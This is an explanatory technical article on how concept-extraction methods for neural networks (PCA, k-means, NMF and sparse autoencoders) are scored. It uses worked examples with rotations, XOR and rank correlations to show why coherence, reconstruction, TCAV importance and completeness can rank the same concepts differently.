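# Why interpretability, faithfulness and usefulness scores disagree about the concepts found in neural networks

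## Concepts found inside networks and the scores that judge them

Concept extraction methods describe what a trained neural network computes in units that people can recognise, such as stripes, wheels or legal language. They find recurring patterns in the numbers the network produces internally as it processes images or text. Nobody specifies in advance which patterns to find, so the results need checking. A pattern may mean nothing to people, or it may be meaningful but play no part in the network's decisions. Researchers have devised several scores to check the results, but these scores often rank the same results differently and are poor predictors of which results will help with a practical task.

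Much of the disagreement arises because people want different things from these concepts. Interpretability is whether a person can make sense of a concept. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the network computes. Usefulness is how well a concept serves a practical task, such as probing (detecting a known property from the network's internal state), steering (changing the network's output by editing that state) or unlearning (removing specific knowledge). In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies of one extraction method, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat these outcomes separately and note that nothing in their definitions makes them agree.

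### Activations and directions

Each layer of a neural network turns the list of numbers it receives into another list, called its activations. For an input x, a layer with p units (neurons) gives a vector a of length p, which is a point in a p-dimensional activation space. The part of the network up to and including that layer, h, turns the input into activations, a = h(x), and the rest of the network, g, turns the activations into the output.

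A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study by the AI company Anthropic of a very small language model, describes a neuron that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One suspected cause is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. Such a combination is a direction in activation space, so researchers in this field use "concept" to mean a direction that they interpret as standing for something in the input. The Anthropic team found a direction for Arabic script that no single neuron came close to matching. Arabic made up 0.13% of the tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) in the training text, but 81% of the tokens on which this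 direction was active.

Someone who already knows which concept to look for can find its direction from labelled examples. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) gathered pictures of a concept, such as striped things, and a set of random pictures. They trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups' activations apart and took the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. This works for any concept a person can illustrate, but researchers also extract concepts without labels to find those that nobody thought to illustrate.

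### Extraction as factorization

Run n inputs through the network and stack their activations as the rows of a matrix A, with n rows and p columns. An extraction method then looks for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to A:

A ≈ UVᵀ

The k columns of V are the concepts, which together form the concept set, or dictionary. Each row of U holds k coefficients, which give the amount of each concept in one input. Multiplying the concepts by these coefficients and adding them up gives the input's rebuilt activations. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) treated clustering and two other techniques in this way, and *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) extended the scheme to sparse autoencoders.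 All four methods minimise the same squared error, ‖A − UVᵀ‖². They differ only in the constraint they put on U and V, which determines what kind of thing a concept can be.

K-means clustering sorts the activations into k clusters and uses the centre of each cluster as a concept. Each input has exactly one concept, so its row of U contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The photograph can count as dog or grass, but not both. The advantage is that the rebuilt activations stay close to values the network actually produces.

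Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the concepts to be perpendicular and of unit length, VᵀV = I. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no other set of k directions gives a smaller squared error. But nearly every concept has a non-zero coefficient on nearly every input, and coefficients can be negative, so PCA may represent the photograph as some amount of one direction minus some amount of another. PCA also favors directions with high variation. Fel and colleagues point out that a dog's head, if it appears in every dog picture, varies too little for PCA to give it much weight.

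Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) allows no negative numbers in U or V. Concepts can therefore add together but not cancel out, so they tend to represent parts of an image, such as a dog's head or grass. NMF requires non-negative activations, which many image classifiers produce.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) lets a small neural network compute the coefficients and allows only a few of them to differ from zero. Its dictionary is usually much larger than the layer it describes. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained, an encoder multiplies the activation vector by a matrix, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero, which yields the coefficients z. A decoder then adds up the dictionary's directions in those proportions to give the rebuilt vector â. Training minimises

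‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the second term, the sum of the coefficients' sizes, penalises using many concepts at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and simply kept the k largest coefficients for each input. An entry of an SAE's dictionary, together with its activation on each input, goes by the name of latent. The numbers can be large: the Anthropic team described 512 neurons with dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents, and Gao and colleagues trained one of 16 million on OpenAI's model GPT-4.

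### Coherence, importance and completeness

The first criteria came from work on image classifiers. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced ACE, a method that cuts the images of one class into segments and groups the segments' activations by k-means. They found it hard to define a concept, so they listed properties that a good one should have. It should be meaningful on its own, its examples should resemble one another and differ from those of other concepts (coherence), and it should matter to the prediction (importance).

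An intruder test measured the coherence of ACE's concepts. Thirty people saw six images at a time and had to pick the one that did not belong. They succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with concepts from a hand-labelled collection. When participants described a group of segments in one word, however, on average only 56% used the most common word or a synonym of it. A near-perfect intruder score therefore shows that people can see that images belong together, but not that they agree on what the images show.

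For importance, Ghorbani and colleagues borrowed a score called TCAV from Kim and colleagues. Let v be the concept's direction and g_k(a) the network's output for class k. The sensitivity of that output to the concept is a directional derivative,

S(x) = ∇g_k(a) · v

which gives the rate at which the output for class k rises as the activations move a little way along v. The TCAV score is the share of the inputs of class k for which S(x) is positive. It runs from 0 to 1 and ignores the size of the effect, so a concept that nudges every zebra picture slightly towards "zebra" scores higher than one that pushes half of them strongly. Correlated concepts can mislead it too. Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, recount a test in which vertical lines were always red and horizontal ones always green: colour earned a high TCAV score from a network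 that had learned to go by the lines.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, had a different complaint. Ten concepts may each have a high TCAV score and still, taken together, account for little of what the network does. Their remedy, completeness, applies to the set as a whole. For each input they keep only the concept scores, meaning how closely each part of the input lies along each concept, with low values cut to zero. They train a small network to turn these scores back into activations, feed the result into g, and count how often the prediction is right. Then

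completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − chance) / (accuracy of the full network − chance)

A set of concepts scores 0 if it does no better than guessing and 1 if it recovers the network's full accuracy. Four concepts reached 0.97 on a classifier of film reviews with 90% accuracy. Since guessing would be right half the time, 0.97 means about 89% accuracy from the concept scores alone.

An example from the same paper shows why scores for single concepts cannot replace completeness. Suppose the inputs are m independent coin flips and the network outputs whether the number of heads is odd. The full set of flips has completeness 1, but removing any one flip drops it to 0, because odd and even are then equally likely. Yeh and colleagues also proposed ConceptSHAP, which divides a set's completeness among its members. Zhang and colleagues use a similar score called fidelity. They pass the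 rebuilt activations straight into g and count the images for which the network's original prediction stays the same, whereas completeness uses the true label.

### Reconstruction, sparsity and automated descriptions

With sparse autoencoders, researchers began to rely more on the quantities in the training objective, partly because they lacked a better measure. Bricken and colleagues set out conditions similar to the earlier ones. People should be able to say when a concept is active and what it does downstream, and the concepts together should explain a good part of the layer's function. They then looked for a single number to guide their work, as test loss guides ordinary training, but found nothing satisfactory. An information-based candidate did not generally track how interpretable the results seemed. They instead used a mixture of inspection, counts of how often concepts fire, reconstruction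 error and toy models with known answers.

Reconstruction has two common forms. The relative error is ‖A − UVᵀ‖ / ‖A‖, the size of what is missing as a fraction of the original. Explained variance compares the error with that of a trivial guess, the average activation ā:

explained variance = 1 − Σ‖a − â‖² / Σ‖a − ā‖²

Explained variance equals 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a method that always returns the average. L0 measures sparsity as the average number of concepts active on an input, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. Allowing more active concepts makes reconstruction easier, so a fair comparison holds L0 fixed. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) observes that most work on improving SAEs has measured success as reconstruction at a given sparsity. *Aligned Training* (2026) still compares dictionaries at matched L0 by explained variance and a score for recovered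 prediction accuracy.

Both quantities are proxy metrics that are easy to compute. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary with unlimited entries could store a separate direction for every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct every vector perfectly at L0 = 1, the best possible result on both metrics, but would reveal no structure. In the dictionaries they trained, raising L0 made latents harder to describe by simple word patterns. Up to a point, however, it also made it easier to find a latent that detected a known property, such as sentiment.

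The recovered-accuracy score, usually called loss recovered, measures how well rebuilt activations preserve a language model's predictions. Researchers replace a layer's activations with the rebuilt ones, let the model predict the next token, and place the resulting loss on a scale from the loss with the layer set to zero (0%) to the original loss (100%). The 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 scored 98.2%. But Gao and colleagues also calculated that training an equally good language model from scratch would take only 10% of GPT-4's training compute, which makes the same reconstruction look rather poor. They prefer this compute comparison because zeroing the layer does so much damage that even a bad reconstruction looks good beside it.

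None of these numbers measures whether a person could understand the latents, and there are millions of them, too many for people to inspect. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced a substitute for inspection by hand, the automated interpretability score. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short description. Using only that description, it then predicted the neuron's activation on other passages. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older model, reached 0.8. Cunningham and colleagues applied the procedure to SAE latents, which scored higher on average than PCA directions or random directions, but the advantage shrank in deeper layers and almost vanished in the last. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo,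 Mallen and colleagues, 2024) simplified the task to a yes-or-no judgment of whether a passage activates the latent, given the description. The score is the judging model's accuracy.

Descriptions that are too broad can score well on the original version. Gao and colleagues cite a neuron that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet a description covering every use of "stop" earned a high score. Yes-or-no tests that include passages where the latent is inactive can catch some of these errors, but they still test only what activates a latent. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that clearly makes the model produce words related to reputation, although no simple description fits the passages that activate it. The opposite failure also occurs. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found that even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates,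 and that the neurons had little or no causal influence of the kind described.

### Where the scores can part

| Score | Judges | Labels needed | Draws on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error | whole set | none | activations |
| Explained variance | whole set | none | activations |
| L0 | whole set | none | activations |
| Loss recovered | whole set | none beyond the text itself | outputs |
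| Completeness | whole set | class of each input | outputs |
| TCAV importance | one concept | class of each input | outputs |
| Coherence | one concept | none, but human judges | inputs |
| Automated interpretability | one concept | none, but a judging model | inputs, and the latent's activations on them |

Coherence and explained variance have almost nothing in common in this table, and coherence can change while explained variance stays the same. If we rotate the k concepts of a PCA dictionary together, replacing V by VR and U by UR, where R is any rotation, the product UVᵀ does not change, so neither does the reconstruction error. But the individual concepts now point in different directions, and recognisable concepts may have become meaningless blends. Reconstruction alone determines the space that the concepts span, but not which directions within it to call concepts. The constraints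 of NMF and the SAE exist largely to narrow that choice.

A concept can also matter for reconstructing a network's activations even if it doesn't affect the output. Fel and colleagues imagine a network classifying an image of a St Bernard on a lawn. A "grass" concept may be essential for reconstructing the activations but irrelevant to the classification, so removing it would worsen the reconstruction score without changing the predicted class.

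Researchers use rank correlation to measure how far two scores agree over a collection of concept sets. It compares only the orders the scores produce. The user study by Yeh and colleagues is a small example. They made images out of simple shapes, five of which determined the correct labels, and used several methods to extract five concepts each. Users looked at the ten image patches closest to a concept and named the shape they had in common. One score is the number of concepts, out of five, on which users agreed. The other is the number of correct shapes they found. Four of the methods scored as follows.

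| Method | Concepts agreed on | Rank | Correct shapes | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues' own | 5.0 | 1 | 5.0 | 1 |
| k-means | 4.75 | 2 | 3.75 | 3 |
| ACE | 4.625 | 3 | 3.0 | 4 |
| PCA | 4.375 | 4 | 3.875 | 2 |

Spearman's rho starts from the difference d between each method's two ranks: 0, 1, 1 and 2. For n items the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

which here gives 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. A value of 1 means identical orders, −1 means exactly reversed ones, and 0 means no tendency either way. Kendall's tau counts pairs instead. Of the six possible pairs of methods, the two scores put four in the same order and two (PCA against k-means, PCA against ACE) in opposite orders, so τ = (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33.

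The low values come from PCA, whose concepts users agreed on least, although they led to more correct shapes than those of k-means or ACE. But PCA's last place on agreement depends on only a few answers. Eight people each judged five concepts per method, giving forty answers for each, of which 35 matched the majority for PCA and 37 for ACE. If one more answer for PCA and two fewer for ACE had matched the majority, the two methods would have swapped places and ρ would have been 0.8.

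## PCA, clustering and non-negative factorization on image classifiers

Zhang and colleagues tested PCA, k-means clustering and non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) on the same image classifiers. They measured how well each method's concepts preserved the classifiers' predictions, and they asked people to recognise the concepts in new images. PCA's concepts preserved the predictions best, but people were worst at recognising them.

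### Preserving predictions and recognising concepts

Zhang and colleagues ran their measurements on two versions of ResNet50, a standard image classifier. One was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the other on CUB, a collection of bird photographs in 200 classes. The network's late layers produce a grid of activation vectors, one for each region of the image. They gave each region its own row in the matrix A, so that a concept could cover part of a picture, such as an eye or a tail. They factorized each class separately and varied the number of concepts from 5 to 50.

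One fidelity measure was the share of images that kept their predicted label. The other looked at the score behind the label:

relative error = Σ|F(x) − F̂(x)| / Σ|F(x)|

F(x) is the network's score for the correct class, and F̂(x) is the same score computed from the rebuilt activations. A drop in the score counts as an error here even if the predicted label stays the same.

PCA had the best fidelity on both measures, and clustering had the worst. NMF was close to PCA but fell further behind as the number of concepts grew. When a classifier ran on activations rebuilt from 30 or more PCA or NMF concepts, its accuracy fell by only 2 to 5%.

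PCA's lead makes sense at this layer, because after it ResNet50 only averages over the regions and applies one linear layer. The error in a class score is therefore the part of the activations that the concepts miss, averaged over the image and multiplied by the weights for that class. PCA makes the missing part as small as possible. This doesn't guarantee the best fidelity, because another method could miss more of the activations, but in directions that have little weight.

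The human study added a third network, Inception-V3, to the two versions of ResNet50. Each of the 157 people recruited online worked with one method on one network, so there were about 17 people per combination. Participants saw an image with one region highlighted, next to five concepts from the same class, each illustrated by five example images. They chose the concept the region belonged to, which they would get right 20% of the time by guessing. They then described each concept in one or two words. The average shares of correct choices were as follows.

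| Network and images | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, CUB | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF beat PCA in all three rows (p < 0.001 for each). Clustering clearly beat PCA only on ResNet50. On Inception-V3, its small lead could easily be due to chance (p = 0.754), although the paper's summary of the results makes no exception for that network. NMF and clustering differed significantly only on Inception-V3 (p = 0.019).

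Participants' descriptions of the concepts gave weaker evidence of a difference between the methods. Zhang and colleagues converted each description into a vector that reflects its meaning and measured how similar the vectors were across participants. On ImageNet with ResNet50, the average similarity was 0.59 for NMF, 0.56 for clustering and 0.52 for PCA, differences that could be due to chance. PCA's score differed significantly only on the bird photographs, where it was 0.59, against 0.70 for both other methods. People could therefore often name PCA's concepts and roughly agreed on the names, but had trouble telling which concept a new image contained.

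Participants in the PCA group also didn't notice how poorly they were doing. On ImageNet with ResNet50, they reported 78.3% confidence but got 37.8% right, while the NMF group reported 77.7% confidence and got 74.4% right. On Inception-V3, the PCA group was the most confident of the three and the least accurate. Ratings of satisfaction and understanding also barely differed between methods, so a questionnaire alone would have missed most of the differences seen in the matching task.

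On ResNet50, the methods rank PCA, NMF, k-means by fidelity and NMF, k-means, PCA by matching. Spearman's rho between the two rankings is −0.5, which is weak evidence by itself because with three methods rho can take only four values (1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1). The case is still informative because we can work out why the order changed.

### Five scores without human judges

Fel and colleagues compared the same three methods on the layer just before the output of three image classifiers. They averaged over ten ImageNet classes, with 16,000 images for each. These are the results for ResNet50:

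| Score | Better if | PCA | k-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error | lower | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Sparsity | higher | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Instability | lower | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Distance between distributions | lower | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Distance to nearest real activation | lower | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Instability measures how much the directions differ when the concepts are extracted from different subsets of the images and each is paired with its most similar counterpart. The distance between distributions measures how far the reconstructed activations, as a set, would have to move to match the original ones. The last score measures how far each individual reconstructed activation is from the nearest activation the network produced.

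The sparsity row gives the proportion of coefficients that are zero, although the paper and Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), both describe it as the proportion that are non-zero. K-means assigns each input exactly one concept, so its share of non-zero coefficients can't be 0.95 if there is more than one concept. With 20 concepts, 19 of every 20 coefficients would be zero, which matches the reported 0.95. *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (2025) reports the same values for k-means (0.95) and PCA (0.00) in an experiment with 20 concepts. If Fel and colleagues also used 20, the L0 on ResNet50 was 1 for k-means, about 11 for NMF and 20 for PCA.

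Each method ranks first on at least one measure. PCA has the lowest reconstruction error and best preserves the overall distribution. K-means is the sparsest and most stable. NMF and k-means tie for staying closest to real activations. PCA may do worse on that measure because it can produce negative numbers, which this layer of the network never does. Across all three classifiers, NMF ranks first alone only once, on the distance between distributions for EfficientNetV2 (0.38, against 0.46 for k-means and 0.47 for PCA).

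### Why PCA has the lowest reconstruction error

PCA's first place on reconstruction was certain before anyone ran the experiment. Any matrix A is a sum of simple pieces,

A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

where the vectors u are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, as do the vectors v, and the sizes σ run from largest to smallest. PCA keeps the first k pieces. Its squared error is the sum of the squares of the sizes it drops, σ²ₖ₊₁ + σ²ₖ₊₂ and so on. This is the minimum that the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem guarantees.

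K-means and NMF also return a product UVᵀ with k concepts, but their products must meet additional constraints. A constraint can raise the lowest possible error but cannot reduce it. PCA usually has a further advantage because it subtracts the average activation first and adds it back at the end, which gives it an extra vector that isn't counted among the k concepts.

The guarantee covers only the data that produced the concepts, and it assumes that all inputs share the same k directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need the second assumption, because it represents each input with a different small set of concepts from a large dictionary. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) studied AlphaEarth, a model that turns satellite data into 64 numbers for every 10-metre square of land. The first 16 PCA directions explained 70% of the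 variance in these numbers, while SAEs with 1,024 latents, about 16 of them active at each location, explained about 97%.

### Rotating two concepts

The earlier argument about rotating a PCA dictionary holds for any mixing that can be undone. Let M be an invertible k × k matrix. Replace the concepts V by VM and the coefficients U by U(M⁻¹)ᵀ. Then

U(M⁻¹)ᵀ(VM)ᵀ = U(M⁻¹)ᵀMᵀVᵀ = UVᵀ

so the rebuilt activations are exactly the same. The number of active concepts can change, though, and so can the images that activate each one most.

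Suppose a layer has two neurons, one that responds to stripes and one that responds to wheels. A zebra gives the activations (4, 0), a striped shirt (2, 0), a bus (0, 4) and a bicycle (0, 2). The clean concepts are the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Turning both by 45 degrees gives a "sum" direction, (1, 1)/√2, and a "difference" direction, (−1, 1)/√2. Each coefficient is the inner product of the activations with the direction:

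| Image | Stripes | Wheels | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 4 | 0 | 2.83 | −2.83 |
| Striped shirt | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| Bus | 0 | 4 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Bicycle | 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both pairs rebuild every image without error. For the zebra, 2.83 times the sum direction is (2, 2), and −2.83 times the difference direction is (2, −2), which add up to (4, 0). But using the sum and difference directions doubles L0 from 1 to 2. The two images that most strongly activate the stripes concept are the zebra and the shirt. For the sum direction, they are the zebra and the bus, and a person would struggle to say what those two have in common.

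The difference direction is more misleading. Its top images are the bus and the bicycle, so it looks like a clean wheels concept. Zhang and colleagues illustrated concepts to their participants by showing top images, which would not reveal the negative coefficients for stripes.

On these four images, PCA would return the rotated pair. After the average, (1.5, 1.5), is subtracted, the squared coefficients total 20 along the difference direction and 2 along the sum direction. No other direction has a larger total than the difference, so it is PCA's first direction and the sum is its second. Stripes and wheels never occur together in these images, so they are negatively correlated, and PCA produces directions whose coefficients are uncorrelated.

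In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) argue that PCA can be trusted to find the right directions only if the true concepts are uncorrelated, lie in perpendicular directions and have unequal variances. They point out that concepts in real images are often correlated, such as jack-o'-lanterns and dark backgrounds.

Their condition on variances may also explain why PCA was so unstable in the comparison by Fel and colleagues. If two concepts vary by nearly the same amount, any two perpendicular directions in the plane they span give almost equally good reconstructions, so a slightly different sample of images can rotate the directions PCA finds by a large angle. Fel and colleagues did not test this explanation. SAEs can be unstable too, and a variant called the archetypal SAE aims to reduce this instability.

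Researchers can also use this freedom to improve a concept set. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) started from the leading directions in CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a shared space. They rotated those directions with Varimax, which makes the squared coefficients of each concept vary as much as possible, so that a few are large and many are close to zero. The rotation didn't make the reconstruction worse, and they found the rotated concepts easier to name, though they judged this from examples.

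One rotation can be better than another only if the activations are distributed unevenly across directions. Zhao and colleagues tested this by comparing real activations with copies in which they had rotated each row at random. For ImageNet photographs, the real activations differed strongly from the rotated copies, while for images of pure noise, two tests detected no difference (p = 0.62 and 0.81). So for photographs, some choices of direction reflect structure in the activations that reconstruction error cannot detect.

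Converting AlphaEarth's 64 numbers into 64 PCA directions loses no information, but it changes what each direction tracks. Benson and colleagues found that a typical original dimension tracked 12 of 20 groups of land features, such as water and cropland, while a typical PCA direction tracked 9. The PCA directions were more specific, but still far from having a single meaning each.

### Completeness under rotation

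Mixing the concepts affects completeness in nearly the same way as it affects reconstruction. If the concept scores are plain inner products, s = Vᵀa, mixing the concepts by M turns the scores into Mᵀs. Yeh and colleagues train a small network to decode the scores. It first multiplies them by a matrix that training can set freely, so it can learn to undo M. The best achievable accuracy is therefore the same for the original and mixed concepts.

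The actual score differs from this because Yeh and colleagues set concept scores below a threshold to zero before decoding. The threshold was 0.2 for the synthetic shapes, 0.3 for film reviews and 0 for animal photographs. Even a threshold of 0 removes negative values, which matters after a rotation.

Another image might show a zebra pulling a small cart, with activations (3, 1). Its coefficient is 2.83 on the sum direction and −1.41 on the difference direction, while the zebra without a cart has coefficients of 2.83 and −2.83. If negative values are set to zero, both images have the scores (2.83, 0), and no decoder can use them to determine which image contains wheels. The clean concepts give (3, 1) and (4, 0), which stay distinct. If the network's output depends on whether there are wheels, rotating the concepts can therefore lower their completeness, even though the coefficients would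 reconstruct the activations perfectly if the negative values were kept.

The lowest reconstruction error also does not ensure the highest completeness. Yeh and colleagues proved that PCA maximises a substitute for completeness, based on squared error, but only under conditions they call extremely stringent. Among other things, the rest of the network must preserve distances, and the full network must predict every label correctly. Real networks can turn a small difference in activations into a large difference in output. On both the synthetic shapes and the animal photographs, the concepts they trained for completeness scored higher than PCA's.

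### NMF as a compromise

NMF would recover the clean concepts from the original four images. It could not produce the rotated pair, because the difference direction contains a negative number and the zebra would need a negative coefficient. Any pair of non-negative concepts that rebuilds all four images exactly must point along the two axes. K-means would also find the right directions here, with cluster centres at (3, 0) and (0, 3), but it would rebuild the zebra and the shirt identically. Its squared error would be 4, while the squared activations sum to 40.

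Zhang and colleagues explain their results along these lines, using eyes and mouths as the two concepts. PCA finds efficient directions that need not be meaningful. K-means finds meaningful directions, but it groups activations by position rather than direction, so it may put weak and strong examples of the same concept in separate clusters. Such duplicates would make it harder to match an image to one of five candidates. That could be why clustering did worse than NMF on Inception-V3, although Zhang and colleagues did not check for duplicates.

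Fel and colleagues favor NMF because it relaxes the restrictions of the other two methods. They think PCA's perpendicular directions suit a single class poorly, because its activations lie close together, but may suit an analysis of all classes at once. *ConSim* (2025) analyzes all classes together when it compares NMF and PCA on text classifiers.

The scores partly support the idea that NMF is a compromise between k-means and PCA. On ResNet50, k-means has a higher reconstruction error than PCA, and NMF closes three quarters of that gap. PCA is less stable than k-means, and NMF closes four fifths of that gap, but it closes less than half of the gap in sparsity. Adding up the ranks over the five scores gives k-means the best total (9, with ties shared), ahead of NMF (10) and PCA (11). The preference for NMF therefore depends on how heavily one weighs the size of each gap, and on the human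 studies that Fel and colleagues cite in its favour.

Other researchers have weighed similar results differently. *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* compares the three methods on a classifier of three-dimensional objects. Accuracy was nearly the same with PCA (99.39%), k-means (99.36%) and NMF (99.25%). The researchers chose k-means, which was the sparsest and scored best on a distance measure of faithfulness (0.32, against 0.39 for PCA and 0.83 for NMF, where lower is better).

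NMF's non-negativity constraint doesn't always determine which directions are right. If the data contained only two images, with activations (3, 1) and (1, 3), separate concepts for stripes and wheels would reconstruct them exactly, but so would two concepts that each point in the direction of one image, and both solutions are non-negative. NMF reliably separates stripes from wheels only if some images contain one without the other.

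NMF is also limited to non-negative activations, but CLIP's image representations contain both positive and negative numbers. *SCoCCA* (2026) applies NMF to them by shifting the data first and reversing the shift after reconstruction. The shift changes what the factorization means. In a layer that sets negatives to zero, an inactive neuron has a value of zero. After a shift, its value is positive, and NMF must reconstruct it from the concepts as if something were present in the image.

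## Importance scores against completeness

Yeh and colleagues introduced completeness because ten concepts can each have a high TCAV score and still explain little together. Several concepts can score high on importance even though they repeat one another, and a concept that matters only in combination with others can score low.

### Concepts that matter only together

The earlier coin-flip example is easiest to analyse with two concepts, c₁ and c₂, each independently present (1) or absent (0) with equal probability. The network outputs 1 if exactly one is present and 0 otherwise (exclusive or, XOR). As before, completeness is 0 for either concept alone and 1 for both together.

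To calculate a derivative, we need a formula that also covers the values between 0 and 1:

f = c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂, so ∂f/∂c₁ = 1 − 2c₂

The derivative is +1 when c₂ is absent and −1 when it is present, so it averages 0. The output is 1 for two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the derivative is positive for only one of them. The TCAV score is therefore 0.5, as we would expect from a direction that raises the output as often as it lowers it. The formula (c₁ − c₂)² matches f on all four inputs and gives the same average and TCAV score.

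ConceptSHAP, the importance score that Yeh and colleagues proposed, gives a different answer. It applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Imagine adding the concepts to an empty set one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much each one raises completeness when it joins. A concept's score is its average contribution:

sᵢ = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] · [η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)]

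Here η is completeness, m is the number of concepts, and the sum runs over every set S of the other concepts. With two concepts, S is either empty or contains the other concept, and each case has a weight of ½. For XOR, each concept's score is ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½.

Only the Shapley value divides completeness among the concepts in a way that meets four conditions. The scores must add up to the completeness of the full set. Concepts that contribute equally to every set must have equal scores, and a concept that never contributes anything must score 0. If we combine two completeness measures in a weighted sum, the scores must combine in the same way.

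### Concepts that repeat one another

Suppose the network's output is c₁, and the extraction method returns the direction for c₁ twice. Both copies have a derivative of 1 and the highest possible TCAV score, but the second copy adds nothing to completeness.

| | XOR | Duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of one concept | 0 | 1 |
| Completeness of both | 1 | 1 |
| Average derivative for each | 0 | 1 |
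| TCAV score of each | 0.5 | 1 |
| Loss of completeness if one is removed | 1 | 0 |
| ConceptSHAP score of each | 0.5 | 0.5 |

ConceptSHAP gives the same scores in both cases, although discarding a concept ruins the explanation in one and does no harm in the other. We have to look at the completeness of the smaller sets to tell these cases apart.

Duplicates can also produce the ten important but insufficient concepts that Yeh and colleagues warned about. For example, a network might perfectly classify inputs into four equally likely classes, one for each combination of c₁ and c₂. Ten copies of c₁ give no information about c₂, so predictions based on them would be right half the time. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time, so completeness is (0.5 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 1/3, regardless of the number of copies. Yet every copy can have a TCAV score of 1 for both classes that require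 c₁.

Importance and completeness can differ even for a single concept. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) links TCAV to necessity, or how reliably the concept is present when the network predicts the class. It links completeness to sufficiency, or how reliably the network predicts the class when the concept is present. For example, being in the cat family is necessary for being a Persian cat, but far from sufficient.

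Their proof for TCAV covers only the last layer and uses the average derivative instead of the share of derivatives that are positive. It also requires the activations of all images assigned to the class to point in nearly the same direction. To keep the error below 0.1, these activations would have to lie within about 3° of the classifier's weight vector, which seems unlikely for a varied class. The link to necessity is therefore more useful as a guide to what TCAV measures than as an exact result.

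### Recovering known concepts

Yeh and colleagues ran their user study on synthetic images in which each of 15 shapes had a 50% chance of appearing. The network learned to predict 15 labels that depended on only five of the shapes. One label recorded whether a single shape was present, while others depended on combinations of shapes, including XOR.

Their method trains the concepts together with the decoder used to measure completeness, so that the concepts predict the labels well. It also includes an interpretability regularizer, which rewards concepts for lying close to their nearest image patches and penalizes similarity between concepts. They compared this method with PCA, k-means and two versions of ACE, one using square patches and the other irregular segments.

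The rank correlation calculated earlier from the user study, between how many concepts users agreed on and how many correct shapes they found, was 0.4 across four of these methods. Including the segment version of ACE lowers it to about 0.2, because that version tied for second on agreement (4.75 out of 5) but users found the fewest correct shapes with it (2.75).

Yeh and colleagues also calculated an alignment score, which needs no users. For each of the five shapes, they found the concept that best detects it, then averaged the detection accuracies. Guessing would score about 0.5. Their method scored 0.98, PCA 0.876, k-means 0.864 and the patch version of ACE 0.741. This is the same order as for correct shapes in the user study.

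ACE did poorly partly because it chose the same concept repeatedly. It formed 15 clusters and kept five by their TCAV scores, which do not penalise a cluster for repeating another. Users could still agree on what a repeated concept showed, so the repetition hurt recovery more than agreement. One PCA concept showed two shapes in all ten of its example images, and K-means returned a concept unrelated to the five relevant shapes.

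The second image experiment used Animals with Attributes, a dataset of photographs of 50 kinds of animal, for which nobody knows the right concepts. Yeh and colleagues' method had the highest completeness on both datasets, and a version trained without the completeness objective scored much lower. This is unsurprising, since the full method trains its concepts on nearly the same quantity that the score measures.

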